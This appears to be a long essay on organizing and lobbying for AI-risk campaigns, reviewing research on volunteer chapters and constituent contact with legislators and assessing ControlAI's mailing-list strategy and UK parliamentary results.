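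The Sierra Club recruited most of its members by post and assigned them to a local group by address. Most had no face-to-face contact with that group, which made many of them similar to petition signers. But they paid dues, which were $39 a year for an individual, so they were probably more committed than someone who signs for free. On average, a local group had about 2,200 members and an elected committee of seven. Across the Club, volunteers had to fill about 12,500 leadership positions, or one for every 60 members.

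Interviewers spoke with 368 group and chapter chairs, about 91% of those they approached, for 50 minutes each by phone. Another 1,624 committee members, roughly half of the total, filled in a 15-page survey about how their committees worked. The researchers combined the answers with the Club's records and with data on each community. Their article covers only the local groups, which depended more on volunteers than the chapters did.

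The researchers measured a group's success by how much its members took part in its activities (member engagement) and how much it improved its leaders' skills (leader development). They also measured public recognition, which was whether officials consulted the group, candidates wanted its endorsement and local media covered it. A council can consult a group and then ignore it, so the study can't show which groups changed policies.

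Groups did better if they had more highly committed activists and ran a strong programme of activities. It also helped to build up the group itself, for example by training leaders, welcoming new members and raising money. Existing resources and a favourable local environment mattered only modestly. Andrews and colleagues found that leadership practices explained far more of the difference between groups. This is encouraging for an AI chapter with little money in a town where few people have heard of superintelligence.

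Teamwork among leaders seems to have helped too. The article's abstract credits leaders who worked "independently", but this is probably a slip for "interdependently", because the article argues for leaders who share a purpose, divide up tasks and agree on how to make decisions. *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, by Han, Andrews and colleagues, found that organisations with more skilled and committed leaders also had more political presence. But it used data on 226 Sierra Club groups and chapters from the same year, so it adds little independent support.

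The chairs described both what their groups did and how well the groups were doing, so a proud chair might exaggerate both and make the activities look more useful than they were. The researchers reduced this risk by checking survey answers against the Club's records. Some of the findings are also close to true by definition. A group that holds more hikes and meetings gives its members more chances to take part, so they will usually look more engaged.

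The researchers also left out groups that the Club was reorganising because they fell below its minimum standards, for example by having no elected committee. Some of these may have collapsed when an important leader left. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes a working group stronger than about why groups fail.

### Who went to Mississippi

Doug McAdam's (1986) study of Freedom Summer compares individuals rather than groups, but it's useful here because everyone in it had already offered to take part. McAdam examined the applications of 720 people who went to Mississippi in 1964 and 241 who withdrew, about a quarter of the total. The work was dangerous, and three civil-rights activists were killed.

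The people who went differed from those who withdrew in three main ways. They belonged to more organisations, had done more civil-rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going. McAdam argues that belief in a movement makes people willing to take part, while experience and supportive friends help them act on that belief.

Anyone who applied to spend the summer registering voters in Mississippi presumably believed in the cause. Conviction may therefore have had a large effect on who applied, even though it isn't one of the three differences between the applicants who went and those who stayed at home.

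The same could be true of AI risk petitions, since most signers already worry about AI. Once someone has booked a place at a chapter meeting, whether they attend might depend more on knowing another person there than on being slightly more worried than the other signers. The booking form could ask whether people know anyone who is coming, and a volunteer could contact those who don't. Friends may matter less for a meeting than they did for Freedom Summer, though, because attending a meeting is much less dangerous.

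To study how taking part affected the volunteers, McAdam later compared them with the people who withdrew. According to a review of his book in Contretemps, he wanted to know whether the volunteers' later activism came from the summer or from characteristics they already had. Kirkus Reviews quotes his conclusion that the summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized the volunteers".

That would support the development account, and comparing the volunteers with people who withdrew is much better than studying the volunteers alone. But the volunteers had more experience and more activist friends before they left for Mississippi. Many would probably have done more activism than the people who withdrew even if none had gone, so the randomised Hong Kong experiment is stronger evidence.

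### An organizing programme that ran out of money

Even an organizing programme that local chapters like can end quickly. In Stepick and colleagues' collection, David Karpf, a scholar and longtime Sierra Club activist, describes a Club programme whose committee he chaired in the early 2000s. Chapters proposed campaigns, and the committee paid for organizers at the 20 most promising sites. Karpf says the programme was popular with chapters and met its goals, so the Club expanded it. A few years later the money ran out and the Club closed the programme, because the few large donors it depended on were less keen on it than everyone else.

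Karpf's account includes no membership figures, so it doesn't show how many activists the organizers recruited or how many left once the funding stopped. Comparing the 20 sites with other chapters wouldn't have shown how much the organizers helped either, because the committee had picked the most promising proposals, and those chapters might have done better than the rest without any help.

Karpf adds that groups find it much easier to raise money for a national advertising campaign than for training or local organizers. An AI group might therefore struggle to fund personal follow-up, even if that would gain it more activists than buying signatures would. If it hires organizers for its chapters, it should agree at the start which of their jobs volunteers will take over and when.

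### Do good leaders produce engaged members?

In all these comparisons of chapters, engaged members might produce good leaders, rather than good leaders producing engaged members. A chapter with 40 keen members can hold a dinner, let volunteers plan it and choose its leaders from several capable people. Even a talented leader can do little of this with four members. Han herself writes that the weaker chapters organised fewer activities partly because too few people would have come to make something like a happy hour worthwhile.

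A chapter's history can also shape how its leaders work. Joy Cushman, an experienced organizer, explains in Stepick and colleagues' collection that chapters which had won by getting hundreds of people involved came to believe in the power of people, while a chapter that had won with a legal brief was more likely to trust expertise. In the same collection, the sociologist Edward Walker argues that a group's resources, its leadership culture and its opponents' weaknesses limit which strategies it can choose. If a strong chapter organizes because it already had many active members, a weak chapter that copies its approach may not get the same results.

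Matching partly addresses this objection. Because each pair came from one association, a more popular cause or a better national office can't explain why one chapter did better. Differences in location or membership can't explain it either, to the extent that Han matched those well. But she couldn't match chapters on everything. The stronger chapter might have started with six close friends, or the weaker one might have just lost its best leader to a job in another city. Watching the chapters for two years doesn't solve this, because they already differed in engagement when she chose them.

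Andrews and colleagues statistically controlled for each group's resources and surroundings, which deals with some of the same alternative explanations across many more groups. But they surveyed the groups only once, so they couldn't tell whether good teamwork or active members came first.

A national organisation could test this by training the leaders of a randomly chosen half of its chapters in spring and the rest in autumn, then comparing the two halves' attendance just before the autumn training. With only 20 chapters, the test would probably detect only a large effect, but the organisation would be training all the leaders anyway. Lisa Renstrom, a former president of the Sierra Club, told the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that investing in local leaders was "a monumental shift" and that the Club was still seeing results. She may be right, but without untrained groups for comparison,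 it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the training.

Han's conclusions are more believable where experiments support them. Her own field experiments and the Hong Kong study both suggest that social contact makes people more likely to act, but none of these experiments tested whether members do more when they help plan events or join short-term teams.

AI chapters also differ from the groups in these studies. The associations Han studied were American, and she acknowledges that most of the people in her research were white and middle or upper class. Environmental groups can often fight for something local, such as a park or a cleaner power station, and see the result. Most decisions about superintelligence are made far from cities like Leeds, so an AI chapter there may find it harder to give its members a sense of progress.

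### Short projects and shared leadership

An AI chapter can still try the easier ideas without waiting for better evidence. One is to give people projects that end. Both strong and weak chapters in Han's study had standing committees, where activists could spend months or years without a clear purpose. Two of the strong chapters also set up campaign teams with a definite goal and an end date. Two chapters are limited evidence, but a team like this takes very little to set up.

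The Leeds chapter could ask three people to get a meeting with a local MP before Parliament's summer break, instead of starting an AI policy committee. Someone who would refuse an open-ended role might agree to a six-week project. When it ends, the team can go out for a meal and discuss what it learned, as Han's stronger chapters often did. Anyone who has had enough can then leave without letting the others down.

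A chapter can also let members make real decisions. The Commons Library describes Voice for Indi, a campaign to make an Australian parliamentary seat more competitive. Almost 500 residents took part in about 50 conversations around kitchen tables. Volunteers signed a short statement of values and could then do more or less what they liked. The independent candidate Cathy McGowan won the seat in 2013. A supporter of Han's ideas chose this single example after it had succeeded, and the election gave everyone a deadline, which an AI chapter would have to set for itself. But asking volunteers to agree to a few shared values and then trusting them would suit a chapter whose leaders are too busy to direct every task.

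Sharing leadership also keeps a chapter from depending on one person. Suppose each leader has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year. If a chapter has three leaders, the chance of losing all of them that year is under 3%, provided they leave for unrelated reasons. The real risk would be higher, since one quarrel could drive out all three.

Adding two names to the website won't help if Ruth still does everything. Andrews and colleagues distinguish a team from a set of committed people who each pursue their own projects. If three people worked separately like that, there would be a large gap whenever one of them quit. At least two people in Leeds besides Ruth should be able to email the members, book the room and reach the MP's office. Ruth can test whether they're ready by missing a meeting and seeing whether it goes ahead.

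## How legislators respond to contact from constituents

Ruth's chapter in Leeds could ask signers to send their MP a prewritten email, write a letter of their own, phone the MP's office or visit in person. The harder requests are worth making only if they influence the MP more than the easier ones, or if the people who agree to them go on to do more. Suppose an appeal to 10,000 signers could produce 140 form emails, 30 personal letters or three visits, depending on which it requested. Going by influence alone, the chapter should ask for visits only if each one influences the MP as much as about 47 form emails. But the visits might still be worth requesting if two of the three visitors ended up helping to run the chapter.

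The best evidence on whether contact from constituents influences legislators comes from experiments in American state legislatures. The evidence on Congress comes mostly from surveys of staff, and there is even less evidence on the UK Parliament.

### How a congressional office handles contact

A member of the House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents and 18 full-time staff. Congress froze the staff number in 1974, according to slides published by NADO (2014), an American association of regional development organisations. An online essay, *Writing Your Representatives*, cites figures showing that a typical member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so staff have to deal with most of them in bulk.

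Legislators' staff first check where the writer lives, because members rarely act on messages from people who can't vote for them. Then they record the subject and which side the writer took. Form emails share the same text, so staff can log hundreds together and send everyone the same reply. A personal email takes longer because someone has to read it to find out what the writer wants. If it contains a striking story or a local fact, that person may pass it to the adviser who covers the subject, or to the member.

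Phone calls are often no more personal than form emails. A junior staffer typically takes the caller's name and address and notes their view. Visitors usually get longer, perhaps 15 to 30 minutes, though often with an adviser instead of the legislator. Visitors can also answer questions and leave a page of notes.

Many offices give the member a weekly report on the subjects that drew the most messages. Fifty emails about AI in one week would be 3% to 5% of the 2013 weekly volume and might appear in that report. The same 50 spread over a year almost certainly wouldn't, so a group should ask its signers to write in the same week.

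Constituents have an advantage in getting meetings. Roll Call's *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts* (2014) quotes a House scheduler who looks first at whether the visiting group includes a constituent. Magee describes a laboratory experiment in which 69 congressional staff filled a mock schedule. They were more likely to schedule requests from constituents, but a link to a political action committee, which funds candidates, made no significant difference.

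Personal donations may matter more. Magee also describes a field experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, describing the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often for donors. An ordinary signer can probably still get a meeting, but it may be with someone junior.

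### How an MP's office handles contact

An MP represents about 100,000 people on average, with a small staff. By convention, MPs act only for their own constituents, so the staff will want to see an address before they do anything. Many people write for help with a problem of their own, such as housing, benefits or a visa. If a letter about AI arrives on the same morning as one from a family facing eviction, the staff will reasonably deal with the family first.

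MPs usually reply to a letter about policy by explaining their position, and their office can send one standard reply to everyone who used the same form email. An MP can also forward a letter to the responsible minister and pass the answer back to the constituent. This is a good reason for Ruth to ask a specific question. A minister can answer "Please take AI seriously" with general assurances, but it's harder to answer "Will the government support a treaty on superintelligence?" that way.

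Most MPs also hold surgeries, regular local sessions where constituents can speak to them. Ruth could attend one without travelling to London, and she'd probably see the MP in person. She's unlikely to change the MP's vote, since MPs usually vote with their party, but she might persuade the MP to ask a parliamentary question.

The People's Vote experiment didn't test whether the messages influenced MPs. For *Who Listens to the Grass Roots?* (2012), Richardson and John recruited citizen groups in eight local areas for a lobbying experiment on elected representatives, so British campaigners can run such tests.

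### Emails in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly split 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's software sent its supporters' emails to only one group. In The Conversation's *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

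The legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. On these figures, the campaign gained one extra vote for every 15 emails. So few emails may have had an effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

With so few legislators, luck could account for much of the 20 points. If each group had 60 members, a simple comparison would put the true gain between about 2 and 38 points. According to the essay, most of the emails were probably form letters, though Bergan's paper doesn't specify. If so, one of the largest effects in this research came from a kind of message that congressional staff rate far below personal letters, calls and visits.

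### Phone calls in Michigan

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) describe a similar experiment they ran during a campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm recruited the callers through patch-through calls, in which it phoned constituents, told them about a teenager who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect them to their legislators. The callers therefore didn't have to be activists, and some may not have heard of the bill before the firm phoned them.

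Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Receiving more calls had no detectable further effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most subjects that a few calls may be enough to influence them. But if the four groups were the same size, each had only 37 legislators, which is too few to show whether 65 calls have a moderately larger effect than 22.

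If 22 calls to a legislator really have as much effect as 65, the campaign needed about 180 calls per extra vote at the lower level and about 540 at the higher. A group with 65 willing callers would then do better to spread them over three legislators. Although it has no control over where its signers live, it can choose which constituencies to recruit in next.

Bergan warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a more publicised and divisive issue. The parties hadn't taken clear positions on the bill in the study, and newspapers had barely covered it. A little-known state bill on AI safety testing would be fairly similar. A national ban on superintelligence would attract far more attention and opposition.

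A later experiment gives some support to the Michigan result. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that Yan (2020) found some evidence that calls from constituents made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill, while a call from the group's employee did not.

### How many messages are enough?

It isn't clear how to apply these results to a larger constituency. Three emails to a New Hampshire legislator amount to about one per 1,000 constituents. If legislators respond to the share of constituents who write, a Leeds MP would need to get about 100 emails. At M+R's typical response rate of 1.4%, one appeal would have to go to about 7,100 signers in the constituency to produce that many, and no AI group is likely to have that many signers in one constituency. If legislators respond to the number of emails, three might be enough in Leeds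 too, provided the MP hears little else about AI.

*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote, which is much harder than changing one legislator's position. The median estimates are 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress. A campaign shouldn't use 2.2 million as a target, because the ranges are huge (810,000 to 17 million for Congress) and even these depend on scaling up from two state experiments by population. The model also assumes that every message adds the same amount, although the Michigan results suggest that the first few calls may have most of the effect.

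### Telling legislators what their district thinks

Letters and calls may work by telling legislators something they didn't know about their voters. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion.

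Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed Butler and Nickerson's data to account for legislators talking to each other. If a legislator who received the survey results told a colleague who hadn't, both might change their votes, and comparing them would understate the survey's effect. Coppock estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. He later found a coding error that had treated all the legislators as equally close in ideology. In his 2016 correction, he concluded that there was too little evidence that the information had influenced legislators who received it indirectly. The correction doesn't undermine Butler and Nickerson's finding about legislators who received their own results.

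A petition can't measure constituents' opinion as Butler and Nickerson's survey did, because people who sign differ from those who don't. An AI group might get more from polling 500 people in an undecided MP's constituency and having Ruth take the results to a surgery. If the poll showed little support, it could push the MP away from the group's position, since the New Mexico legislators moved towards whatever their voters thought.

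### What congressional staff say

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies and trains congressional offices, has repeatedly asked staff how much different kinds of contact might influence a member who hasn't reached a firm decision. Slides NADO published give the share of staff who answered "some" or "a lot".

| Contact | Some or a lot of influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 97% |
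| Personal letter | 90% |
| Personal email | 88% |
| Phone call | 86% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% |
| Form letter | 54% |
| Form email | 51% |
| Social media comments | 42% |

Visits have a bigger lead when only answers of "a lot" are counted. The campaign group RESULTS's *We're Doing It Right!* reports that 46% of staff gave this answer for face-to-face meetings, while Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* gives 19% for personal emails. Constituents can visit a local office instead of travelling to Washington, and *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* reports that 94% of staff thought these local visits had influence. Petitions come second from bottom, just above postcards, on a later chart from the Congressional Management Foundation.

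These answers may not match how members vote. Staff know that they're supposed to value constituents, and few would admit to ignoring them. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists said policymakers pay more attention to lobbyists than to constituents, and suggests that policymakers may tell each audience what it wants to hear. "Some influence" could also mean anything from a changed vote to a line in the weekly report. And the question is about undecided members, but on many bills nearly every member has already decided or will follow their party.

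*Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015), a study of voting records by a former Missouri state senator, found that constituent contacts seemed to have a substantial effect on which bills passed, while donations had no significant effect. However, Smith didn't control who contacted whom, and people may write more often about bills that already have a good chance of passing.

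A face-to-face meeting doesn't always work either. In one experiment by Camp and colleagues, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well met 22 of the 24 state legislators assigned to him and briefed them on bills to help veterans. They were no more likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators he didn't brief. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about four percentage points. The veteran was there as an expert advocate, and most of the legislators presumably weren't his own, so the result doesn't show that constituents' visits fail. But it does suggest that Ruth should spend less of her visit explaining how AI works and more of it making clear that she and her neighbours vote in Leeds.

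### Form letters, personal letters and AI

According to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, 70% of congressional staff said that fewer than 50 personal emails would get their office's attention. Only 16% said that fewer than 50 form emails would lead their office to consider the request. AI groups should still use form emails, because they are much easier to collect, they may have worked in New Hampshire, and people who send them at least learn who represents them.

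John Cluverius explains in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) why a large number of messages no longer impresses legislators. Receiving many letters used to show that many people cared enough to write, or that a group had spent a lot to persuade them. Now 10,000 emails cost about as much to produce as 100. In a December 2025 survey by Ohio State University (2025), 21.7% of respondents had contacted a member of Congress in the past year. About a fifth of those people had used a third-party platform such as an advocacy website, and about a quarter had signed a petition addressed to the member.

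AI could make personal letters as easy to mass-produce as email made form letters. A campaign could have a chatbot write a different message for every signer, and software that looks for matching text wouldn't catch them. But the surveys were done when an unusual letter was good evidence that a constituent had spent half an hour on it. If staff can no longer assume that, they may discount Ruth's letter along with the chatbot's. It is unclear how much offices already do this. A group that campaigns about AI would look particularly foolish if an office caught it using a chatbot this way. The group could instead write the first and last lines of an email and leave the middle for the signer.

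A personal letter can still fail if the legislator disagrees with it. Bergan and two colleagues showed local American officials an email about the minimum wage from a fictional constituent. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought she understood the issue less well, was less sincere and was less typical of the community. They rated her understanding higher if she summarised and cited a study, and doing so had no drawbacks. Saying only that she had read a lot about the subject helped less. Ruth could therefore use two sentences to mention one report and what it found.

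### A few regulars or many one-time writers

None of these experiments tested whether a chapter that can get 12 letters to its MP this year would do better with 12 people who each write once or three people who each write four times. The Michigan study varied the number of calls, but only within two weeks and on one bill. FARE, an American food allergy charity, advises supporters not to become a legislator's "pen pal", because staff may come to see constant letters as harassment. That advice is sensible for someone who sends the same message every week, but it may not apply to three people who visit in spring, send the MP a relevant report in summer and thank her in autumn for asking a question.

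Magee describes the closest trial, which tested an organizing campaign against selling alcohol to young people. Researchers randomly chose which of 15 communities in rural Minnesota and Wisconsin would get the campaign. Over two and a half years, organizers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, of whom 141 met monthly to lead the work. Police, alcohol sellers and event sponsors changed their practices, and sellers became less likely to serve young people. This is good evidence that sustained local organizing can change what institutions do. It doesn't show that the 141 who met monthly mattered more than the other recruits, and persuading a town's shops is easier than persuading a government to sign a treaty.

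An AI group with signers across Britain could test whether MPs respond more to many single letters or to a few constituents who stay in touch. In a random half of 100 constituencies, it could ask 12 signers per constituency to write to their MP once each. In the other half, it could ask three signers per constituency to keep in touch with their MP all year. It would then count how many MPs in each half had asked a question about AI risk in Parliament. With 50 MPs in each half, the group would probably detect a difference as large as 10% of MPs in one half against 33% in the other, but could easily miss a smaller one.

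The MP's response may also affect whether signers keep going. In another experiment that Magee describes, researchers tried several ways of keeping 1,905 volunteers reporting on local public services. Neither praise from local leaders nor a nomination from a neighbour affected how often they reported, but evidence that the government was responding to their reports did help. If the MP forwards Ruth's letter to a minister, the chapter should tell everyone who wrote, and then ask them to take the next action.

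## ControlAI and other AI campaigns that work through mailing lists

ControlAI has a statement for politicians to sign, but its *Campaign Statement* page asks members of the public to contact their representatives instead. New supporters therefore start with something harder than signing a petition. Those who do it have already acted as constituents, though ControlAI still has to get them to do it again.

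### What ControlAI asks people to do

If Ruth had come across ControlAI first, she would probably have arrived from a video, since in its first year or so the group worked on 14 videos with online creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. In August 2026, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, had a "Take action" button directly under the headline, linking to the tool for writing to a representative. Further down, ControlAI told visitors that over 125 British lawmakers supported its campaign, partly because they had received thousands of messages "from people like you".

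That line is a sensible answer to people who doubt that MPs read their letters. But it may overstate the letters' effect, since an assessment of the campaign attributes only a small part of that support to constituents' emails.

ControlAI next asks people to join its weekly newsletter. In June 2026 it claimed more than 200,000 readers and promised them "emails to act" along with the news. The newsletter is ControlAI's main way to get people to act repeatedly, because each issue can include a new request.

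After that, ControlAI invites people to join other supporters. On its British page, it suggests contacting an MP first and then signing up for one of its local Citizens Chapters. It describes the chapters to Americans as "social, welcoming spaces". It has also invited people to an online chat server through its profile on Bluesky, a social network. If the development account is right, a chapter should do more than another email to turn Ruth into an activist.

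ControlAI's 2025 guide *How to Help* directs individuals to an automated form for writing to their senators, or to their MP in the British version, and then to a list of other actions. In countries where ControlAI has no tailored advice, supporters get a template for emailing officials themselves. Organisations that have contacted more than five officials can have a call with ControlAI's staff.

Offering calls only to organisations that have already done some work is a good way to ration staff time, but it leaves out people like Ruth, who might have written to her MP three times without anyone at ControlAI noticing. Individuals who feel out of their depth can email the group, but they have to get in touch first. ControlAI could offer a call to anyone who uses its tool on three separate occasions. There would probably be few of them, and they would be unusually keen.

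Some supporters get training from Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. A volunteer's *Cheat Sheet* for meeting American legislators recommends Torchbearer's course, Democracy in Practice. It also advises accepting a coffee if the office offers one, because the visitor is there to build a relationship. This focus on relationships is much closer to organizing than anything in the newsletter.

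### How personal the messages are

ControlAI's email tool supplies the text, so most emails sent through it are presumably form emails. Congressional staff say they take these less seriously than personal letters, although form emails may have changed votes in New Hampshire.

The group also writes scripts for phone calls. 5 Calls, an American website that helps people call their members of Congress about many issues, credits ControlAI with the content of its script *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their models, report serious safety incidents and submit systems for testing before release. Callers give their name, city and ZIP code, ask the member to cosponsor the bill, and add two sentences about why. 5 Calls tells callers who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office counts the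 call.

The script includes nothing about the caller except where she lives, but it makes a specific request about a specific bill, which an office needs to log a call. It also reaches people who already call Congress regularly. But the callers use somebody else's website, so ControlAI probably never learns who they are and can't thank them, invite them to a chapter or ask them to call again when the bill reaches a vote.

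### What the totals show

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), gives the most useful figures in a summary of the group's results from December 2024 to January 2026. More than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used ControlAI's tools to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages. Other figures come from the group's web pages and the 2026 assessment that lgonza co-wrote.

| Figure | Date | Whom it covers |
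|---|---|---|
| 160,000+ messages | December 2024 to January 2026 | US and UK |
| 30,000+ people who sent them | December 2024 to January 2026 | US and UK |
| 10,000+ emails | By May 2026 | UK subscribers |
| 200,000+ people on the mailing list | May to June 2026 | About 25% UK, the rest US |
| 195,000+ messages | By June 2026 | Unclear (on ControlAI's US page) |

By August 2026, ControlAI said on its home page only that it helps "tens of thousands" of people contact their representatives, which could mean 30,000 or 90,000.

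The 30,000 people sent 160,000 messages, or about 5.3 each, but one visit can produce several messages. An American who writes to both senators and their representative in one visit sends three, so the average doesn't show how many times people came back.

The British figures allow a slightly better estimate. If British subscribers sent about 10,000 of the 160,000 messages, Americans sent the other 150,000. Each person must have sent at least one message, so at most 10,000 of the 30,000 people were British, and between 20,000 and 30,000 were American. That makes 5 to 7.5 messages per American, or roughly two rounds of writing to all three of their members of Congress, so some people probably came back. But if the tool also let Americans write to a governor or state legislators, each person could have sent all their messages in a single visit.

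Even if the average were exactly two visits, we still wouldn't know how many regulars ControlAI has. Suppose everyone is American and writes to all three of their members of Congress on each visit. The total would be 162,000 messages if 27,000 people wrote once and 3,000 wrote nine times, but also if 6,000 wrote once and 24,000 wrote twice. In the first case, ControlAI has 3,000 excellent candidates for a phone call, while in the second, nobody has written more than twice. Records from petition sites and the Save Darfur group suggest that the first case is closer to the truth, because a few people usually account for most of the activity.

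The share of subscribers who have written to their senators is uncertain. Dividing the 30,000 people who had acted by January 2026 by the 200,000 on the list gives 15%. Over about a year, that would be close to the typical non-profit's 0.14 actions per subscriber, or better if many people acted more than once. But the list reached 200,000 at some point before May, and if it averaged only 100,000 while people were writing, the share would be 30%. Some of the 30,000 may also have followed a link from a video, written to their senators and never subscribed. If half did that, and the list was already at 200,000, only 7.5% of subscribers had written.

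It's also hard to tell whether people are sending more or fewer messages than they used to. They sent the first 160,000 in 14 months, or about 11,400 a month. If the 195,000 on the American page is a later version of the same total, they sent another 35,000 in the next five months or so, about 7,000 a month. That looks like a slowdown, but ControlAI may not have updated the page since spring. If the 195,000 covers only Americans, the increase was nearer 45,000.

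British subscribers seem to write much less than American ones. About 50,000 British subscribers sent 10,000 emails, or one for every five people, whereas Americans sent about one per person. Part of the reason is that a British subscriber has only one MP to write to, while an American has two senators and a representative. That would explain a threefold gap, but the actual gap is about fivefold. ControlAI might have asked Americans to write more often, or there may have been more bills in Congress to write about.

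### What ControlAI would need to count

A better record would follow people from the date of their first message. Suppose 2,000 people first used the tool in March 2025. ControlAI could count how many of them used it again in the third, sixth and twelfth months afterwards. If the counts were 300, 200 and 180, ControlAI would be losing people early and then keeping a steady core. If they were 300, 100 and 20, almost everyone would have gone within a year, even though the running total of messages would have risen every month.

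ControlAI should count separate visits rather than messages. It would also need to record how often it asked, so that people who never received a request aren't counted as having ignored one.

The tool's records alone would miss people who became more active in a chapter. Matching those records to the chapters' attendance lists would identify these people and show whether chapter members write more often than other subscribers, though self-selection could explain some of the difference.

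### How 125 British politicians came to sign

lgonza's assessment looks at what ControlAI achieved in the UK. It isn't independent. Both of its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the assessment ends by recommending that people fund the group. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had started 16 months earlier with no contacts in Parliament. They emailed politicians they had never met, held more than 160 meetings and asked each person to sign. About 48.5% of those who weren't already supporters signed.

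British subscribers' emails to politicians directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures, according to lgonza. That's 4% to 8% of the total, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings.

The difference is so large that it would remain even if the estimate were far off, but the comparison somewhat understates the effect of the emails. If an MP agrees to a briefing because 15 constituents have written to her, and signs at the end of it, her signature is credited to the briefing. ControlAI presumably credits emails only when a politician mentions them or signs without a meeting.

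Briefings don't seem to explain all the other signatures either. If 48.5% of 160 meetings ended in a signature, about 78 politicians signed that way and 47 signed some other way. The real split could differ in either direction, because one meeting may include several politicians and some had signed before their meeting. lgonza credits five to ten signatures to constituents, which may still leave several dozen politicians who signed after an email from ControlAI's staff or because a colleague had. Letters from voters may have helped with some of those too.

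### The case against spending more on constituents

ControlAI's record suggests that hiring another policy adviser is a better way to collect politicians' signatures than building a larger mailing list. Its three advisers worked for 16 months and gained an average of roughly 2.5 signatures each per month. At that rate, one adviser would have needed about two to four months to gain the five to ten signatures that came from emails. Running the British mailing list may well have taken more staff time than that, even before counting the cost of finding 50,000 subscribers.

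About half of the Westminster signatories are members of the House of Lords, who have no constituents. Letters from voters couldn't have put electoral pressure on them, and a campaign that relied on such letters might have missed them.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and two of them show how slow the route through the public can be. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, relies on pressure from constituents and has 75,523 registered supporters. It has won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI gained about 94 a year. Zero Hour asks politicians to back a particular bill, though, which is a bigger commitment than signing a statement.

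Greenpeace's Climate Vote project had hundreds of staff and trained 2,500 volunteers. It collected 223,737 pledges from voters and produced 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. Pledging to vote with the climate in mind is a lot like signing a petition, so few petition signers may take the next step either, even when a rich and experienced organisation asks them to.

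Events can also get more attention from lawmakers than any letter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger, who says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That month, others heard about a meeting he had planned with one member of Congress, and about six came, asking basic questions such as how much time was left. A campaign that is turning lawmakers away for lack of staff has little reason to pay for more letters asking for their attention.

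### The case for it

The politicians who signed first were probably the easiest to persuade. ControlAI had more than 110 supporters in the UK by the end of January 2026 and 125 in early May, and it was still advertising "over 125" in August. The staff may have been busy with other work, such as a proposed amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an emergency. But about 600 of the 650 MPs still haven't signed. Many of them have presumably ignored several emails from ControlAI already, and another adviser sending more may not help, because MPs can ignore a lobbyist more comfortably than they can ignore a voter.

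ControlAI is also starting to ask MPs for more than a signature. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026. An MP risks very little by signing a statement, but a bill needs a majority, and supporting one would probably put an MP at odds with their party if the government opposed it. Da Rui and Fournes expect politicians in that position to want public support before they act.

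The strongest precedent in lgonza's comparison is the Big Ask, a campaign Friends of the Earth started in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion calling for a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. No other campaign in the comparison combined so many letters with such a large change in the law. However, Friends of the Earth also had at least 120 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed by themselves.

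AI companies are lobbying too. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, companies outnumbered everyone else by nearly nine to one. The comparison isn't like for like, because ControlAI mainly talks to backbench MPs and peers, but ControlAI has no prospect of getting as many meetings as the companies. It does have 50,000 British subscribers, most of whom can vote.

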